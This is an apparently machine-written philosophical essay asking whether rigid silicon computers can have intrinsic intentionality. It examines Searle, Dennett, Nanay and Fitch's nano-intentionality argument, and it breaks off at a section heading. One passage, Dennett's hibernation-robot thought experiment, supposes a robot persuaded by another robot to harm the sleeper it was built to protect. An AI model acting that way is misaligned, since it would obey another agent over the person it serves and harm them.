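# Can silicon computers have intrinsic intentionality if they do not rewire themselves as brains do?

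## What is intrinsic intentionality, and why are computers said to lack it?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that Paris is crowded in August is about Paris, and a child's worry over Harry Potter is about a boy who never existed. In this philosophical sense, the word does not mean doing something on purpose. Someone who realises that their train has left is in a state with intentionality, even though they did not choose to realise it. Philosophers have long disputed whether a computer can have such states, or whether its states are about things only because people treat them that way. The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch proposed in *Nano-intentionality* that living cells have a rudimentary aboutness that no existing computer shares.

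Franz Brentano brought the word "intentionality" back into philosophy in 1874 and held that it distinguishes mental phenomena, which all have it, from physical phenomena, which never do. He was puzzled partly by its logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) illustrates with two examples. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a person can love Anna Karenina, who does not exist. Since ordinary physical relations require both things to exist and intentionality apparently does not, it is hard to see which physical arrangement could amount to it.

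The content of a state is what the state is about and how it represents that thing as being. Someone who believes that the chemist's is open until six has a belief about a particular shop. If the shop closes at five, the belief is false, but it is still about that shop. Any account of content has to allow for this kind of error, called misrepresentation, and that is difficult. Suppose that a thought were simply about whatever caused it, and that a man on a dark road takes a cow for a horse. A cow caused his thought, so by this rule he was thinking of a cow, or perhaps of a horse-or-cow-in-bad-light. Either way, the rule implies that he made no mistake, so it cannot account for misrepresentation.

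A road sign reading "Paris 40 km" has content, and it can be wrong if the highway department put it up in the wrong place. But the sign is about Paris only because people chose the letters and know how to read them. Under other conventions, the same paint could have announced a speed limit. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A driver's belief that Paris is forty kilometres away seems different, because nobody has to interpret her brain for the belief to be about Paris. If the belief is about Paris without depending on any interpreter, it has intrinsic intentionality, which some authors call "original" intentionality.

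Computers seem at first to be like the sign, whose meaning comes from people. A printed encyclopedia is a large collection of signs, and a computer that stores its text and answers typed questions is a more convenient encyclopedia. A chess computer has some states that track the position on the board, but people gave it the goal of winning and people interpret its moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejects the conclusion that no artefact could ever have intentionality like ours, describes this reasoning and calls it persuasive but not really an argument.

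### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

"Intrinsic" is confusingly ambiguous here. It can mean that a state's aboutness does not depend on an interpreter. It can also mean that a thing's internal make-up alone determines what its states are about, so that an exact physical duplicate would have the same thoughts whatever its past and surroundings.

A property can depend on more than a thing's internal make-up without depending on anyone's interpretation. For example, a hollow in the desert is an impact crater only if something fell from the sky and struck the ground there. A hollow of exactly the same shape that a mining company dug with excavators is not an impact crater, however anyone interprets it. Beliefs may well be similar. A belief may be about Paris partly because of the believer's dealings with the city, in person or through other people's talk, without anyone having given it that content.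 The philosopher Tyler Burge argued for a view of this kind in the 1980s, denying both that internal make-up fixes content and that content is a matter of interpretation.

From here on, "intrinsic" means only that a thing's intentionality does not depend on an interpreter. If it also meant that the intentionality is determined solely by what is inside the thing, every theory that ties content to history, function or learning would by definition fail to explain intrinsic intentionality, in people as well as machines.

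### Searle's case against computers

The best-known argument that computers lack intrinsic intentionality comes from the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He directed it first at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the general thesis behind this claim, that a computer with the right program thereby has a mind.

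Searle asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised at following them, that his answers match a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, although he has done everything that a computer does in running the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Alan Turing had described a similar set-up in 1948, in which a person carries out a chess program on paper and need not know that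 the game is chess.

Searle concludes that a program is not enough by itself for thought, whatever material it runs on, which is a narrower claim than the one he is known for. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also thinks that an artefact with neurons enough like ours would think, and he leaves open whether some quite different chemistry could do the job, which he compares to asking whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll. He says that stones and water pipes are the wrong stuff and that only something with the causal powers of a brain will do, but he never identifies those powers. The Chinese room therefore does not directly support the idea that silicon cannot have thoughts about things. Someone who believes that has to name the power silicon lacks, which Fitch tries to do.

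The main reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still knows no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand things too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

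The memorising step is weaker than it looks, because a system can be inside a man without its states being his states. David Cole made the point in 1984 with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each of a person's neurons is itself conscious. The neurons would find it incredible that their exchange of chemicals added up to someone who understands English. They might all think in Chinese, and the person would still know only English. So what a part can or cannot understand is poor evidence about the whole. This does not show that the whole room understands, and Searle has a point when he complains that the reply merely insists that it does. The room establishes that good answers alone do not prove understanding, but not that no program could produce it.

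Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the world. Searle observes that this concedes his main point, because it adds something other than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, receiving some Chinese symbols from the camera and handing out others that move the legs. He knows none of this and understands no more than before. But this again describes only the man's understanding, which leaves open whether the whole robot understands. A story about failing to understand a language also may not support a conclusion about aboutness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument does not directly support Searle's move from machine understanding to consciousness and intentionality, and it allows that a robot might have beliefs and desires at the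 level of a dog's without understanding any human language.

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least manipulates symbols. He withdrew even that in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). On the textbook definition, a thing computes if it passes through states that count as zeros and ones according to a set of rules. But being a zero, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property. Engineers may let four volts stand for one digit and seven for the other, or build the whole device from water pipes. So a voltage is a symbol only relative to someone who assigns it that role. If roles can be assigned freely enough, Searle says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He grants that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out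 the wall, but he thinks the deeper problem would remain. He compares it to the case of a chair-shaped rock that explorers might find, which functions as a chair only for people who sit on it or think of it as one.

If this is right, the computer's calculating is as derived as the meaning of its output. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, resists the argument, and one of his notes gives a useful distinction suggested by a referee. Many systems, including walls, may have states that someone could map on to the steps of a program, but a system implements the program only if the physically stored program interacts causally with the rest of the device in the right way. This seems a good answer to the wall example, and it partly answers the deeper worry too. Although counting seven volts as "one" is a convention, the processor's different behaviour at seven volts and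 at four is not. Endicott also complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three ways: for what lower-level properties determine, for what a certain vocabulary can define, and for what is real as opposed to derived or merely "as if". Physics may well contain no definition of "symbol", but it would not follow that symbols are unreal.

Even if Searle's argument is right, showing that a computer lacks intrinsic intentionality would take some further fact about its physical processes or its history. Searle applies the argument to the brain as well and concludes that the brain is not intrinsically a computer either, but nobody infers from this that brains have no thoughts about anything. A chip, too, is a physical object with its own causes and effects, whatever one thinks of describing it as a computer.

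### Dennett's denial

Dennett agrees with Searle that the intentionality of artefacts is derived, but argues that human intentionality is derived in just the same way. He therefore rejects the contrast between people and machines by denying that people have intrinsic intentionality.

His first example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When a quarter drops in, the tester enters a state that one could interpret as "a genuine US quarter is here now". Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, triggers the same state, and people call that an error. But nothing inside the device makes it an error, because physical law links the state to slugs of the right size and weight as firmly as to quarters. Only the purposes of the makers and owners make the device a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

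Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama had quarter-balboas struck from US quarter stock, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The tester goes into the same physical state as before, but in Panama a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug. What counts as a mistake has therefore changed without any change in the machine. Dennett adds that if the local bottler chose this tester because it can detect quarter-balboas, even its first acceptance of one is correct, since that is now what the tester is for. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone gives it that job. Because people have memories and this device does not, Dennett also imagines adding a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 coins after ten years' service, and asks whether that would make a difference. It is hard to see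 how it could. But a counter does not change how the device sorts coins, so the example leaves open what a machine that learned from its coins would be like.

Many philosophers accept this about vending machines but refuse to extend it to people. Dennett challenges them with the case of Jones, who travels without knowing it to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist could tell the animals apart. When Jones looks out of the window at a schmorse, does he falsely believe that he sees a horse, or truly believe that he sees a schmorse? Believers in intrinsic intentionality tend to say that there must be a fact about which belief he really has, even if it is hard to discover. Dennett says that Jones is just a fancier coin tester, and that where the case supports both readings equally well, there is nothing further to discover.

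He proposes a thought experiment to weaken the contrary intuition. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter is risky because somebody may build a motorway through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move. For four hundred years the robot must find energy, recognise danger and make plans that no designer foresaw. It must also monitor its own states and report on them. Other robots on similar missions will compete with it for fuel, so it will need to judge whether to form alliances. It may set itself projects that last a century, and another robot may persuade it to do something that harms the sleeper it was supposed to protect. On the view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot never really decides or plans anything, and everything it does gets its meaning from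 the sleeper.

Dennett then points out that biologists already describe us in the same way. Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to carry genes into the future, and genes can no more act for themselves than the sleeper can. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of where its design came from, then so is ours. A shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, since each gets its meaning from its place in a larger scheme of purposes. Those purposes ultimately come from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

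This argument has a gap. A road sign owes its content to the people who interpret it, but natural selection, as Dennett himself insists, interprets nothing. A thought that got its content from selection would therefore not owe that content to an interpreter, so the content would be intrinsic in the sense adopted above. Dennett replies that the evolutionary record does not contain an organ's function as a plain fact. Biologists work out functions by assuming good design and asking what a feature would be good for, and sometimes several answers fit equally well. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, for example, the signal from its eye could have meant "fly", which would make it false, or "small dark moving thing", which would make it true. Dennett sees no deeper fact that could decide between them. If he is right, function itself depends on interpretation, and so does the content of every thinker's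 thoughts. His argument rests mostly on this claim about function, which people can reject while accepting that evolution explains our capacity for thought.

### Nanay's objection

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, disputes the biology instead. He first asks what "derived" must mean to apply to both computers and humans. A computer's intentionality counts as derived because the programmer's design, which is external to the computer, explains it. Human intentionality is derived in the same way only if natural selection explains it, at least in part. He adds that this is a minimum requirement, because something could have an external explanation without being derived in the relevant sense.

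Philosophers of biology dispute whether selection can explain why a particular individual has a trait. Elliott Sober holds that selection only removes individuals. An animal might have a daughter with a useful new trait and a son without it. If the son dies young and the daughter has a child who inherits the trait, the grandchild has it because a mutation produced it in the mother and she passed it on. The uncle's death made no difference to the grandchild's body. Karen Neander argues that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, with changes building up from one generation to the next. Nanay does not settle the dispute, though he lists earlier papers of his own among the defences of Neander's side. He does establish that Dennett's symmetry between minds and machines depends on one of the contested answers. That is a real weakness in the argument, but a smaller one than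 the "misunderstanding" of natural selection that his abstract announces. As Nanay notes when discussing a separate argument of Sober's about levels of explanation, Dennett could also retreat a little, because he needs selection to explain only why intentionality is present in the human population, not why any particular person has it.

Even if Dennett is right that all intentionality is derived, people and computers could still differ in how they get it. The bottler in Panama changes what the coin tester's state means by giving the machine a new job, but nobody can change what Jones's thoughts are about in that way. If he comes to think about schmorses, it will be because of his own interactions with them. The hibernation robot is somewhere in between, since an engineer gave it its goals but it has four centuries of its own experience. Nanay notes that most defenders of thinking machines,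 unlike Dennett, deny that a computer's intentionality has to be derived. He finds their case more promising now that some systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines for them. Their opponents need to find a difference between how such a system changes and how a brain does, and Fitch looks for it inside the single cell.

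## What exactly does the argument from plasticity claim?

Fitch begins with how cells rearrange their own structure without help from any brain. On his view, a normal cell that does this in response to damage, the location of nutrients, or anything else in its individual experience is pursuing a goal of its own. He calls this capacity nano-intentionality and regards it as a microscopic form of aboutness. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2008) explains the idea behind *Nano-intentionality* with wound healing. When someone cuts a finger, the nearby cells close the wound with tissue that fits that particular gap, although no gene could have specified where the knife would land. Fitch's claim covers eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. They make up animals and plants, and some, such as amoebas, live alone.

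Teleomechanist, another blog, quotes three conditions from the paper. The cell can respond to circumstances that are at least somewhat novel, for which evolution has not specifically prepared it through its DNA. It can discover an adaptive response through its own trial and error, where "adaptive" is used as in physiology, for an adjustment that helps a living thing cope. And it can build the result into its own structure, which then records what has happened to that cell. Fitch says that the cell "remembers" only in a non-mental sense, so his explanation of the mind does not presuppose one.

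The condition about novelty matters for the dispute with Dennett. If a cell only carried out responses that natural selection had already prepared, its goals would be as second-hand as those of his hibernation robot. But a response that one cell has worked out for itself has a different origin. Selection still explains why cells have the capacity at all, as Fitch accepts. (Dennett, according to Conscious Entities, says that he and Fitch agree and that the quarrel is a misunderstanding.)

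In a 2015 essay for general readers on the website Edge, Fitch defined nano-intentionality more loosely, as the capacity of cells to respond to events by rearranging their molecules and changing their form. He gives three examples. An amoeba engulfs a bacterium. After a person goes jogging, their muscle cells make more myosin, a protein that muscles need in order to contract. A neuron extends its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals, in response to the activity around it.

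These examples do not all meet the conditions from 2008. Amoebas have always eaten bacteria, so a meal is hardly a novel circumstance, and it need not leave a lasting record in the amoeba. The muscle cell keeps a record, since a runner's muscles differ from other people's. But it makes the extra myosin because its genes provide for that response to exercise, and it does not seem to try anything else first. The neuron comes closest to meeting the conditions, if it puts out several branches and keeps only some of them.

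A change of form is a weak condition by itself. A footpath changes shape as people walk on it, and nobody thinks the path is about the walkers. The stricter definition's conditions about novelty and trial and error exclude footpaths, so Fitch's argument is stronger with that definition.

### The loop through the body

In the Edge essay, Fitch places this capacity within a larger circuit, which he introduces in reply to a sceptic. The sceptic's worry, which Fitch traces to Kant, is that minds never make direct contact with the things they think about. Light from a tree reaches the eye and vibrations from a bell reach the ear, but neither the tree nor the bell enters the brain. The sceptic therefore suggests that thoughts may have no real connection with their objects, and that aboutness may be an illusion.

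Fitch answers that there is at least one exception, a person's own body, and credits this idea to Schopenhauer. When someone decides to raise her arm, the decision takes the form of neural firing. At the neuromuscular junction, where a nerve ending meets a muscle fibre, this firing makes the muscle contract. The thought therefore acts physically on the thing it is about. This refutes the sceptic's claim that there are no exceptions, although it does not yet explain how anyone thinks about Paris.

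The circuit continues beyond the muscle. Suppose a woman is learning to play darts. Neurons in her brain fire and, through her spinal cord, make her arm muscles contract. The dart sticks in the wall to the left of the board, so the world has changed slightly. Light from the dart reaches her eyes and causes more neurons to fire. Some of her neurons then change. Their synapses, the junctions between neurons, strengthen or weaken, and their branches extend or withdraw. When she throws again, the signals to her arm come from a slightly different brain. Fitch says that living brains complete this circuit every day.

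His example is that if his readers remember anything of the essay tomorrow, some of their neurons will have changed form. Here perception changes neurons, but reading involves little action beyond moving the eyes and turning pages. Presumably he means only that a brain belongs to a body in which such circuits keep running, not that every memory has to come from a complete circuit.

Nano-intentionality is therefore different from the loop. An amoeba has nano-intentionality without having a brain, and a neuron in a dish would have it without muscles or eyes. The loop needs nano-intentionality for its last step, in which what the woman sees alters the cells that moved her arm.

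The argument also needs that last step to distinguish brains from machines, because the physical contact between nerve and muscle does not. A computer can drive a motor that moves a robot's arm as physically as a nerve moves a person's. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are a kind of computation, agrees with Searle that sensors and motors do not give a robot intrinsic intentionality, because they only turn signals into symbols and back. But the eye also converts light into nerve impulses, so conversion cannot be the whole difference. Fitch answers that the throw changes the structure of the woman's brain but would not change that of a rigid chip.

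### The argument in steps

The reasoning of the Edge essay, set out as premises, is roughly this:

1. Living brains close the loop. Their activity causes actions, the actions change what they perceive, and what they perceive changes the structure of their neurons.
2. A rigid silicon chip cannot close the loop.
3. If a system does not close the loop, the symbols and values that it computes have no intrinsic causal connection to the world.
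4. Symbols without such a connection mean only what people take them to mean.
5. So whatever the states of a computer built from rigid chips mean, their meaning is derived.

Fitch does not separate premises 3 and 4, although they are different claims, and does not define "intrinsic", whose meaning in premise 3 is unclear. Dennett's coin tester is causally connected to quarters, but it never learns anything, so by premise 3 this connection is not intrinsic. The most natural reading is that the connection is not intrinsic because an engineer set it up, whereas the darts player formed her own connection to the dartboard by throwing and missing, and she continues to correct it. On this reading, premise 3 is about who or what established the connection. Premise 4 then becomes fairly plausible, because a connection that the system alone established is not obviously derived from anyone else.

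The conclusion about computers does not depend on premise 1, which belongs to the other half of Fitch's case, that people, chimpanzees and dogs do have intrinsic intentionality. Showing that the loop is necessary for intrinsic intentionality could rule computers out, but it would not establish that dogs have intrinsic intentionality. In the Edge essay, Fitch writes that the loop "grants" our mental activities their intrinsic intentionality, which suggests that the loop is sufficient. He is more careful in the 2008 paper, where he calls nano-intentionality a "necessary building block" for cognition. He also says there that most cells in the body have it, so calling it sufficient for cognition would imply that organs such as the liver think.

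As the blog Conscious Entities describes the paper, cells that work together form an information-processing system. The system inherits a small degree of aboutness from its cells and adds new capacities of its own. Once it can model several options and accept or reject them, it has full consciousness and intentionality proper. According to the blog, this is surprising because at least half of the explanation now depends on how neurons process information, and a computer might process information that way too.

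This complaint is fair, but it does not defeat Fitch's position. However engineers arrange the cables in a power grid, no current flows unless something generates it. If aboutness is similar, Fitch can accept that organisation explains most of it and still insist that living cells are necessary. But aboutness may instead be like a traffic jam, which depends entirely on how the cars are positioned relative to one another and is not present to any degree in a single car. Brains have both living cells and organisation, so studying brains alone will not settle which comparison is right.

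Conscious Entities also doubts that the cell has any intentionality to begin with. It argues that an amoeba is fit to survive much as a large black cloud is fit to rain, that there is no meaning in this, and that observers read any apparent purpose into the amoeba. The comparison is unfair to Fitch's stricter definition, since clouds do not try out responses and record the ones that work. Still, a response can only "work" by some standard, and Fitch needs to say whose standard it is. If he says the standard is the amoeba's own survival, he is relying on more than a capacity to change shape.

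### How strong is the claim?

Fitch has stated the contrast with computers in stronger and weaker forms. In 2008 he wrote that no "existing" computer or component shares the capacities he describes. He offered this as an empirical distinction between brains and the artificial systems of the day, so a single new machine with those capacities could make it out of date.

Fitch drew the contrast again six years later, for a different purpose. In *Toward a computational framework for cognitive biology* (2014), he described neurons as living matter that modifies itself and transistors as "etched and fixed". He concluded that dividing the nervous system into hardware and software is misleading, because a neuron's change of form is itself part of learning. Fitch calls in the same paper for more computational theory in the study of minds, so he evidently does not object to the idea that brains compute.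 His objection in the Edge essay is that computing alone does not amount to meaningful thought.

His strongest statement is in the essay, where he writes that the loop "cannot in principle be closed in a rigid silicon chip". But he also writes that silicon computing will depend on human interpretation "for the foreseeable future", and he allows that someone may eventually design a computer with nano-intentionality. His reassurance about thinking machines depends on nobody having designed one yet.

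The word "rigid" makes these statements consistent. If the last step of the loop is a change in the system's own form, then nothing that keeps the same form can complete it, whatever it is made of. This is true in principle only because it is nearly true by definition, and it would be just as true of a brain set in resin. The further claim that the computers people actually build are rigid in the relevant way could turn out to be false. Fitch's argument is therefore about rigidity, not silicon as a material. Premise 2 would not apply to a silicon device that rewired itself through its own trial and error.

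### Three versions of the argument

In the Edge essay, Fitch says that silicon computers lack the ability "to change their detailed material form—and thus their future computations". The change he requires could be mainly about material form or mainly about future computations, and some of his remarks about cells suggest a third reading. The three readings lead to different arguments.

The material version requires the system's physical structure to be rearranged. This version is closest to Fitch's wording, which mentions "engraved" chips and growing dendrites. It makes premise 2, that chips cannot close the loop, easier to defend, because a chip's printed circuits do not grow new branches. But it makes premise 3 harder to defend. For example, two letter-sorting machines might respond differently when the letters for one street keep coming back undelivered. One moves a metal chute, and the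 other changes a number in a table that controls which chute opens. Both then send the letters to the right van. It is hard to see why moving the chute should give a machine a connection to the street that changing the number doesn't.

On the stored-state version, events only have to change stored states that govern later processing. The word "thus" in Fitch's phrase supports this reading, since it suggests that a change of form matters because of what the system will compute afterwards. This version makes premise 3 more plausible, because if nothing that happens to a system ever affects how it responds later, any fit between its symbols and the world must come from somewhere else, most likely from its makers. But premise 2 becomes harder to defend, because computers store new states all the time. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, contrasts their fixed wiring with their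 flexible memory. To save the premise, a defender would have to say that only some stored changes count, perhaps those that a system arrives at through its own actions and their results. Whether a particular computer makes such changes would then depend on how people have programmed and use it.

The self-maintenance version requires the system to change itself in ways that keep it in existence. Fitch's examples of damage and nutrients suggest this reading, as does his use of "adaptive" in its physiological sense. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-making, for what they considered the defining property of living things. *From Maps to Metabolism* gives the cell as the paradigm case, because a cell continually regenerates its own molecular machinery. Premise 2 is again easy to defend for ordinary computers, which depend on technicians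 for repairs and on a power company for current. This version also supplies the standard of success that was missing from the amoeba example, since a bad enough response kills the amoeba, and this may help account for misrepresentation.

Premise 1 is the problem with this version. People learn the capital of Mongolia and the rules of bridge, but few of the resulting changes in their neurons keep them alive. Some changes, such as those behind an addiction, endanger them. A defender can reply that the neurons belong to an organism that maintains itself as a whole. But then the changes in the neurons no longer explain why a thought is about Mongolia, and the defender still has to connect that thought with staying alive.

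Conscious Entities asks what would happen if a computer simulated the parts of an amoeba, perhaps down to its molecules, and suggests that Fitch, who wants a wholly naturalistic theory, could hardly exclude the simulation. The versions of the argument give different answers. The computer fails the material version because the chip stays the same when the simulated amoeba changes shape. It may well pass the stored-state version, because the stored description of the amoeba changes with every simulated event and determines what happens next. It probably fails the self-maintenance version, because the amoeba repairs only a simulated membrane and the real computer still needs a technician. Naturalism does not decide between these answers. Someone can believe that everything about an amoeba is physical and still hold that a simulation leaves out the physical property that counts, but they need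 to explain why that property counts.

A defender of the argument has to keep to one version from the first premise to the last, because switching partway can make the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose someone supports premise 2 by pointing out that a chip's circuits do not move, and then supports premise 3 by saying that a system which learns nothing has no connection of its own to the world. Each statement is reasonable, but together they do not support the conclusion, because a computer whose circuits do not move may still learn a great deal.

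### Why leave out bacteria?

Fitch's 2008 proposal covers only eukaryotic cells, so it excludes bacteria, which have no nucleus. Teleomechanist cannot find a reason for this. One of the paper's examples is an amoeba looking for food by chemotaxis, or movement in response to chemicals, and bacteria can do this too. The blog compares Fitch's proposal with one by Stuart Kauffman and Philip Clayton, who treat a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient as a simple case of an organism acting on its own behalf. A cell without a nucleus can meet all the conditions they suggest for a minimal agent of this kind: it must reproduce with heritable variation, perform at least one cycle of work, have a natural boundary, do work that builds and propagates its own organisation, and be able to choose between at least two alternatives.

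Bacteria seem to meet Fitch's own conditions only in part. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while conditions are improving. It detects an improvement by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, which is recorded by chemical tags on its receptor proteins. This is a kind of trial and error, with a record in the cell's own structure. But the record is short-lived, and the bacterium evolved to do exactly this task, so it is doubtful that it meets the condition about novelty.

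Some bacteria go further by cutting a fragment from the DNA of an invading virus and inserting it into their own, which lets them recognise the virus if it returns. Evolution gave them this method without specifying the virus, just as it provided the means of healing without specifying the cut. The record also lasts, although it is less clear that the bacterium found its response by trial and error. *All living cells are cognitive*, a review article, credits bacteria and similar cells with regulatory networks that adapt them to stress, signalling between cells and multicellular coordination. It also covers DNA repair, and response to damage is the first example Fitch gives in summarising his own idea.

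One possible reason for the restriction is learning. In his 2023 paper, Fitch grants that bacteria behave in complex, goal-directed ways but mentions learning and memory only in single-celled eukaryotes, citing, among other works, *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* by Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021). If learning is what sets eukaryotes apart, it is presumably also what matters for aboutness. That favours the stored-state version, which computers have the best chance of satisfying. Another possible reason is that most bacteria have a stiff cell wall and cannot flow around their food as an amoeba does. That would suit the material version, but it would make the beginnings of aboutness depend on a soft outer surface. The self-maintenance version gives no reason to exclude bacteria, since they maintain themselves as amoebas do.

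The restriction to eukaryotes looks even odder in a later use of Fitch's term. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, a speculative paper that attributes a "proto-consciousness" to single cells, also associates nano-intentionality with eukaryotes. But it bases the capacity on the plasticity of individual biomolecules, and bacteria are also full of biomolecules that change shape.

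Fitch could accept that bacteria have nano-intentionality, and his Edge essay may already do so. There he calls nano-intentionality a feature of "life on Earth" and does not mention eukaryotes, although the only bacterium in the essay is the one that the amoeba eats. Including bacteria would not weaken premise 2, because it would not extend nano-intentionality to computers. But the argument would then start from something less like a thought, so it would have to rely more on the way neurons work together, which, according to Conscious Entities, might suit a computer just as well.

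## What changes physically when a brain learns, and when a chip does?

The first two premises of Fitch's argument are largely about physics. We can find out whether brains and chips alter their own structure as they learn without first deciding what makes a state about something. Fitch's 2023 paper reviews the evidence about brains in far more detail than the Edge essay. He wrote it partly to criticise neuroscientists and designers of artificial neural networks who treat the strength of the connections between cells as the only place a brain stores what it has learned.

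### Synapses, spines and branches

When the woman learning darts adjusts her throw, the quickest changes happen at synapses that already exist. At a typical excitatory synapse, the sending neuron releases glutamate. Some of the receptors it binds to, called NMDA receptors, open only if glutamate has reached them and the receiving neuron has just fired. Calcium then flows into the receiving neuron and activates enzymes that change the strength of the synapse. A connection therefore tends to strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, as the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s.

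Fitch points out that such a change lasts for hours or, at most, days. Yet people keep motor skills and the meanings of words they learned as small children for life. The next candidate for a lasting record is the dendritic spine, a tiny knob on a dendrite. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which grow, change shape and disappear as an animal learns. But even the longest-lasting changes in their shape probably persist for only a few months, and maintaining a synapse uses a good deal of energy. Fitch agrees with several earlier critics that synapses are too changeable to be the brain's only long-term store.

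A neuron can also form a synapse where there was none, by extending a thin protrusion that touches another neuron. Sticky proteins called cadherins then hold the two cells together using little energy, and the connection can stay stable for months. In the visual cortex of macaques learning to make a perceptual judgement, researchers saw new branches sprout from axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, while other branches withdrew. Fitch also cites an experiment by Biane and colleagues in which connections in animals' motor cortex changed during motor learning, but only in the relevant circuits. Blocking plasticity impaired the learning.

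The experiment by Biane and colleagues supports premise 1 better than the macaque observations do, because the researchers interfered with the changes instead of only watching them. If new connections were a side effect of learning, preventing them should not have affected learning. But the experiment was only about learning, and a woman who could never get better at darts would still be aiming at the board, so the result leaves the question of aboutness open.

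The branching of a neuron's dendrites affects what the cell responds to. In a neuron with two branches, when several signals arrive close together on one branch, their electrical effects do not fully add up, and the cell may stay silent. The same number of signals spread over both branches can make it fire. The cell therefore works roughly like a detector of activity on both branches together. If its synapses move or a dendrite gets thicker, the same signals may have a different effect. Real dendrites also have channels at their branching points that let each branch apply its own threshold, which gives a single neuron about the power of a small multilayer artificial neural network.

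In the Edge essay, Fitch links changes in material form to changes in future computations with the words "and thus", which is therefore accurate for neurons. A neuron's shape helps determine its output, so a change of shape also changes a stored state that governs later processing. Because the two kinds of change usually happen together in a neuron, it is hard to use neuroscience to decide between the material version of the argument and the stored-state version. Devices in which one kind of change happens without the other can help show which one matters.

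### Genes, and how much a neuron can store

The slowest changes Fitch discusses are in which genes a cell uses. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but a liver cell differs from a neuron because it uses different genes. Proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA and make nearby genes more or less active, typically staying attached for hours or days. Chemical tags on the DNA, or on the proteins it winds around, can make whole stretches of genes available or unavailable for much longer. In a neuron, these tags may last for decades while using almost no energy.

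The most durable changes in a neuron are tags that affect the whole cell. They would make an excellent long-term memory, but Fitch admits that nobody knows how far adult neurons use them to record their individual histories. It is also unclear how such a tag could preserve the strength of one connection among thousands, so these changes have the weakest known link to learning.

Changes in gene expression can alter the brain's wiring. A young songbird hears adult song and stores it before it can sing. When the bird later begins to practise, cells in one of the brain areas that control singing stop making a cadherin that repels certain axons and start making one that matches them, and new synapses form. But all birds of the species presumably go through the same switch, so it looks like a change that evolution prepared and would not meet the novelty condition in Fitch's 2008 definition. The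 details of each bird's song reflect what it has heard.

Fitch roughly estimates how much a brain could store in these ways. A neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, whose strengths together hold perhaps 1 to 10 kilobytes. A table recording which of the cortex's 10<sup>10</sup> neurons connects to which would have 10<sup>20</sup> entries. Development rules out most of those connections, but if each neuron could still form or withdraw a connection with just ten others, the wiring could store 10<sup>11</sup> bits.

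That is about 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. It is only ten bits per neuron, roughly a thousandth of the lower estimate for synaptic strengths. Fitch intends the figure to be cautious, and the true capacity may be much larger. By his numbers, though, most of the capacity would still be in the strengths, so the clearest advantage of rewiring is that it lasts and needs little upkeep.

Fitch's figures for genes need more care. Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors, and he counts the possible combinations if each is either present or absent. He then notes that there are vastly more combinations than synapses in the brain, but this compares a number of possible states with a number of parts. Ten coins can land in 1,024 ways and record only ten yes-or-no answers. Likewise, 1,600 switches hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and the cell needs most of those settings to stay alive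 and remain a neuron.

Fitch describes all of this as computation. Genes regulate one another in patterns that work like AND, OR and NOT gates, and he calls each neuron "a complex computer in its own right". He also cites the engineer Kwabena Boahen's proposal to build dendrite-like processing in silicon, which Boahen argues could cut the energy use of artificial neural networks by a factor of 400. But such a chip would copy how dendrites combine signals, and it could do that without growing anything.

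Fitch mentions models of single neurons in which learning alters only the synapses while the inner layers stay fixed, and he compares this to "freezing" the dendrites. He also recommends treating a cell's form as constant when studying electrical activity over milliseconds, because the form changes much more slowly. So if plasticity makes the darts player's present thought be about the board, it does so mainly through changes that happened before she had the thought.

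### What moves inside a chip

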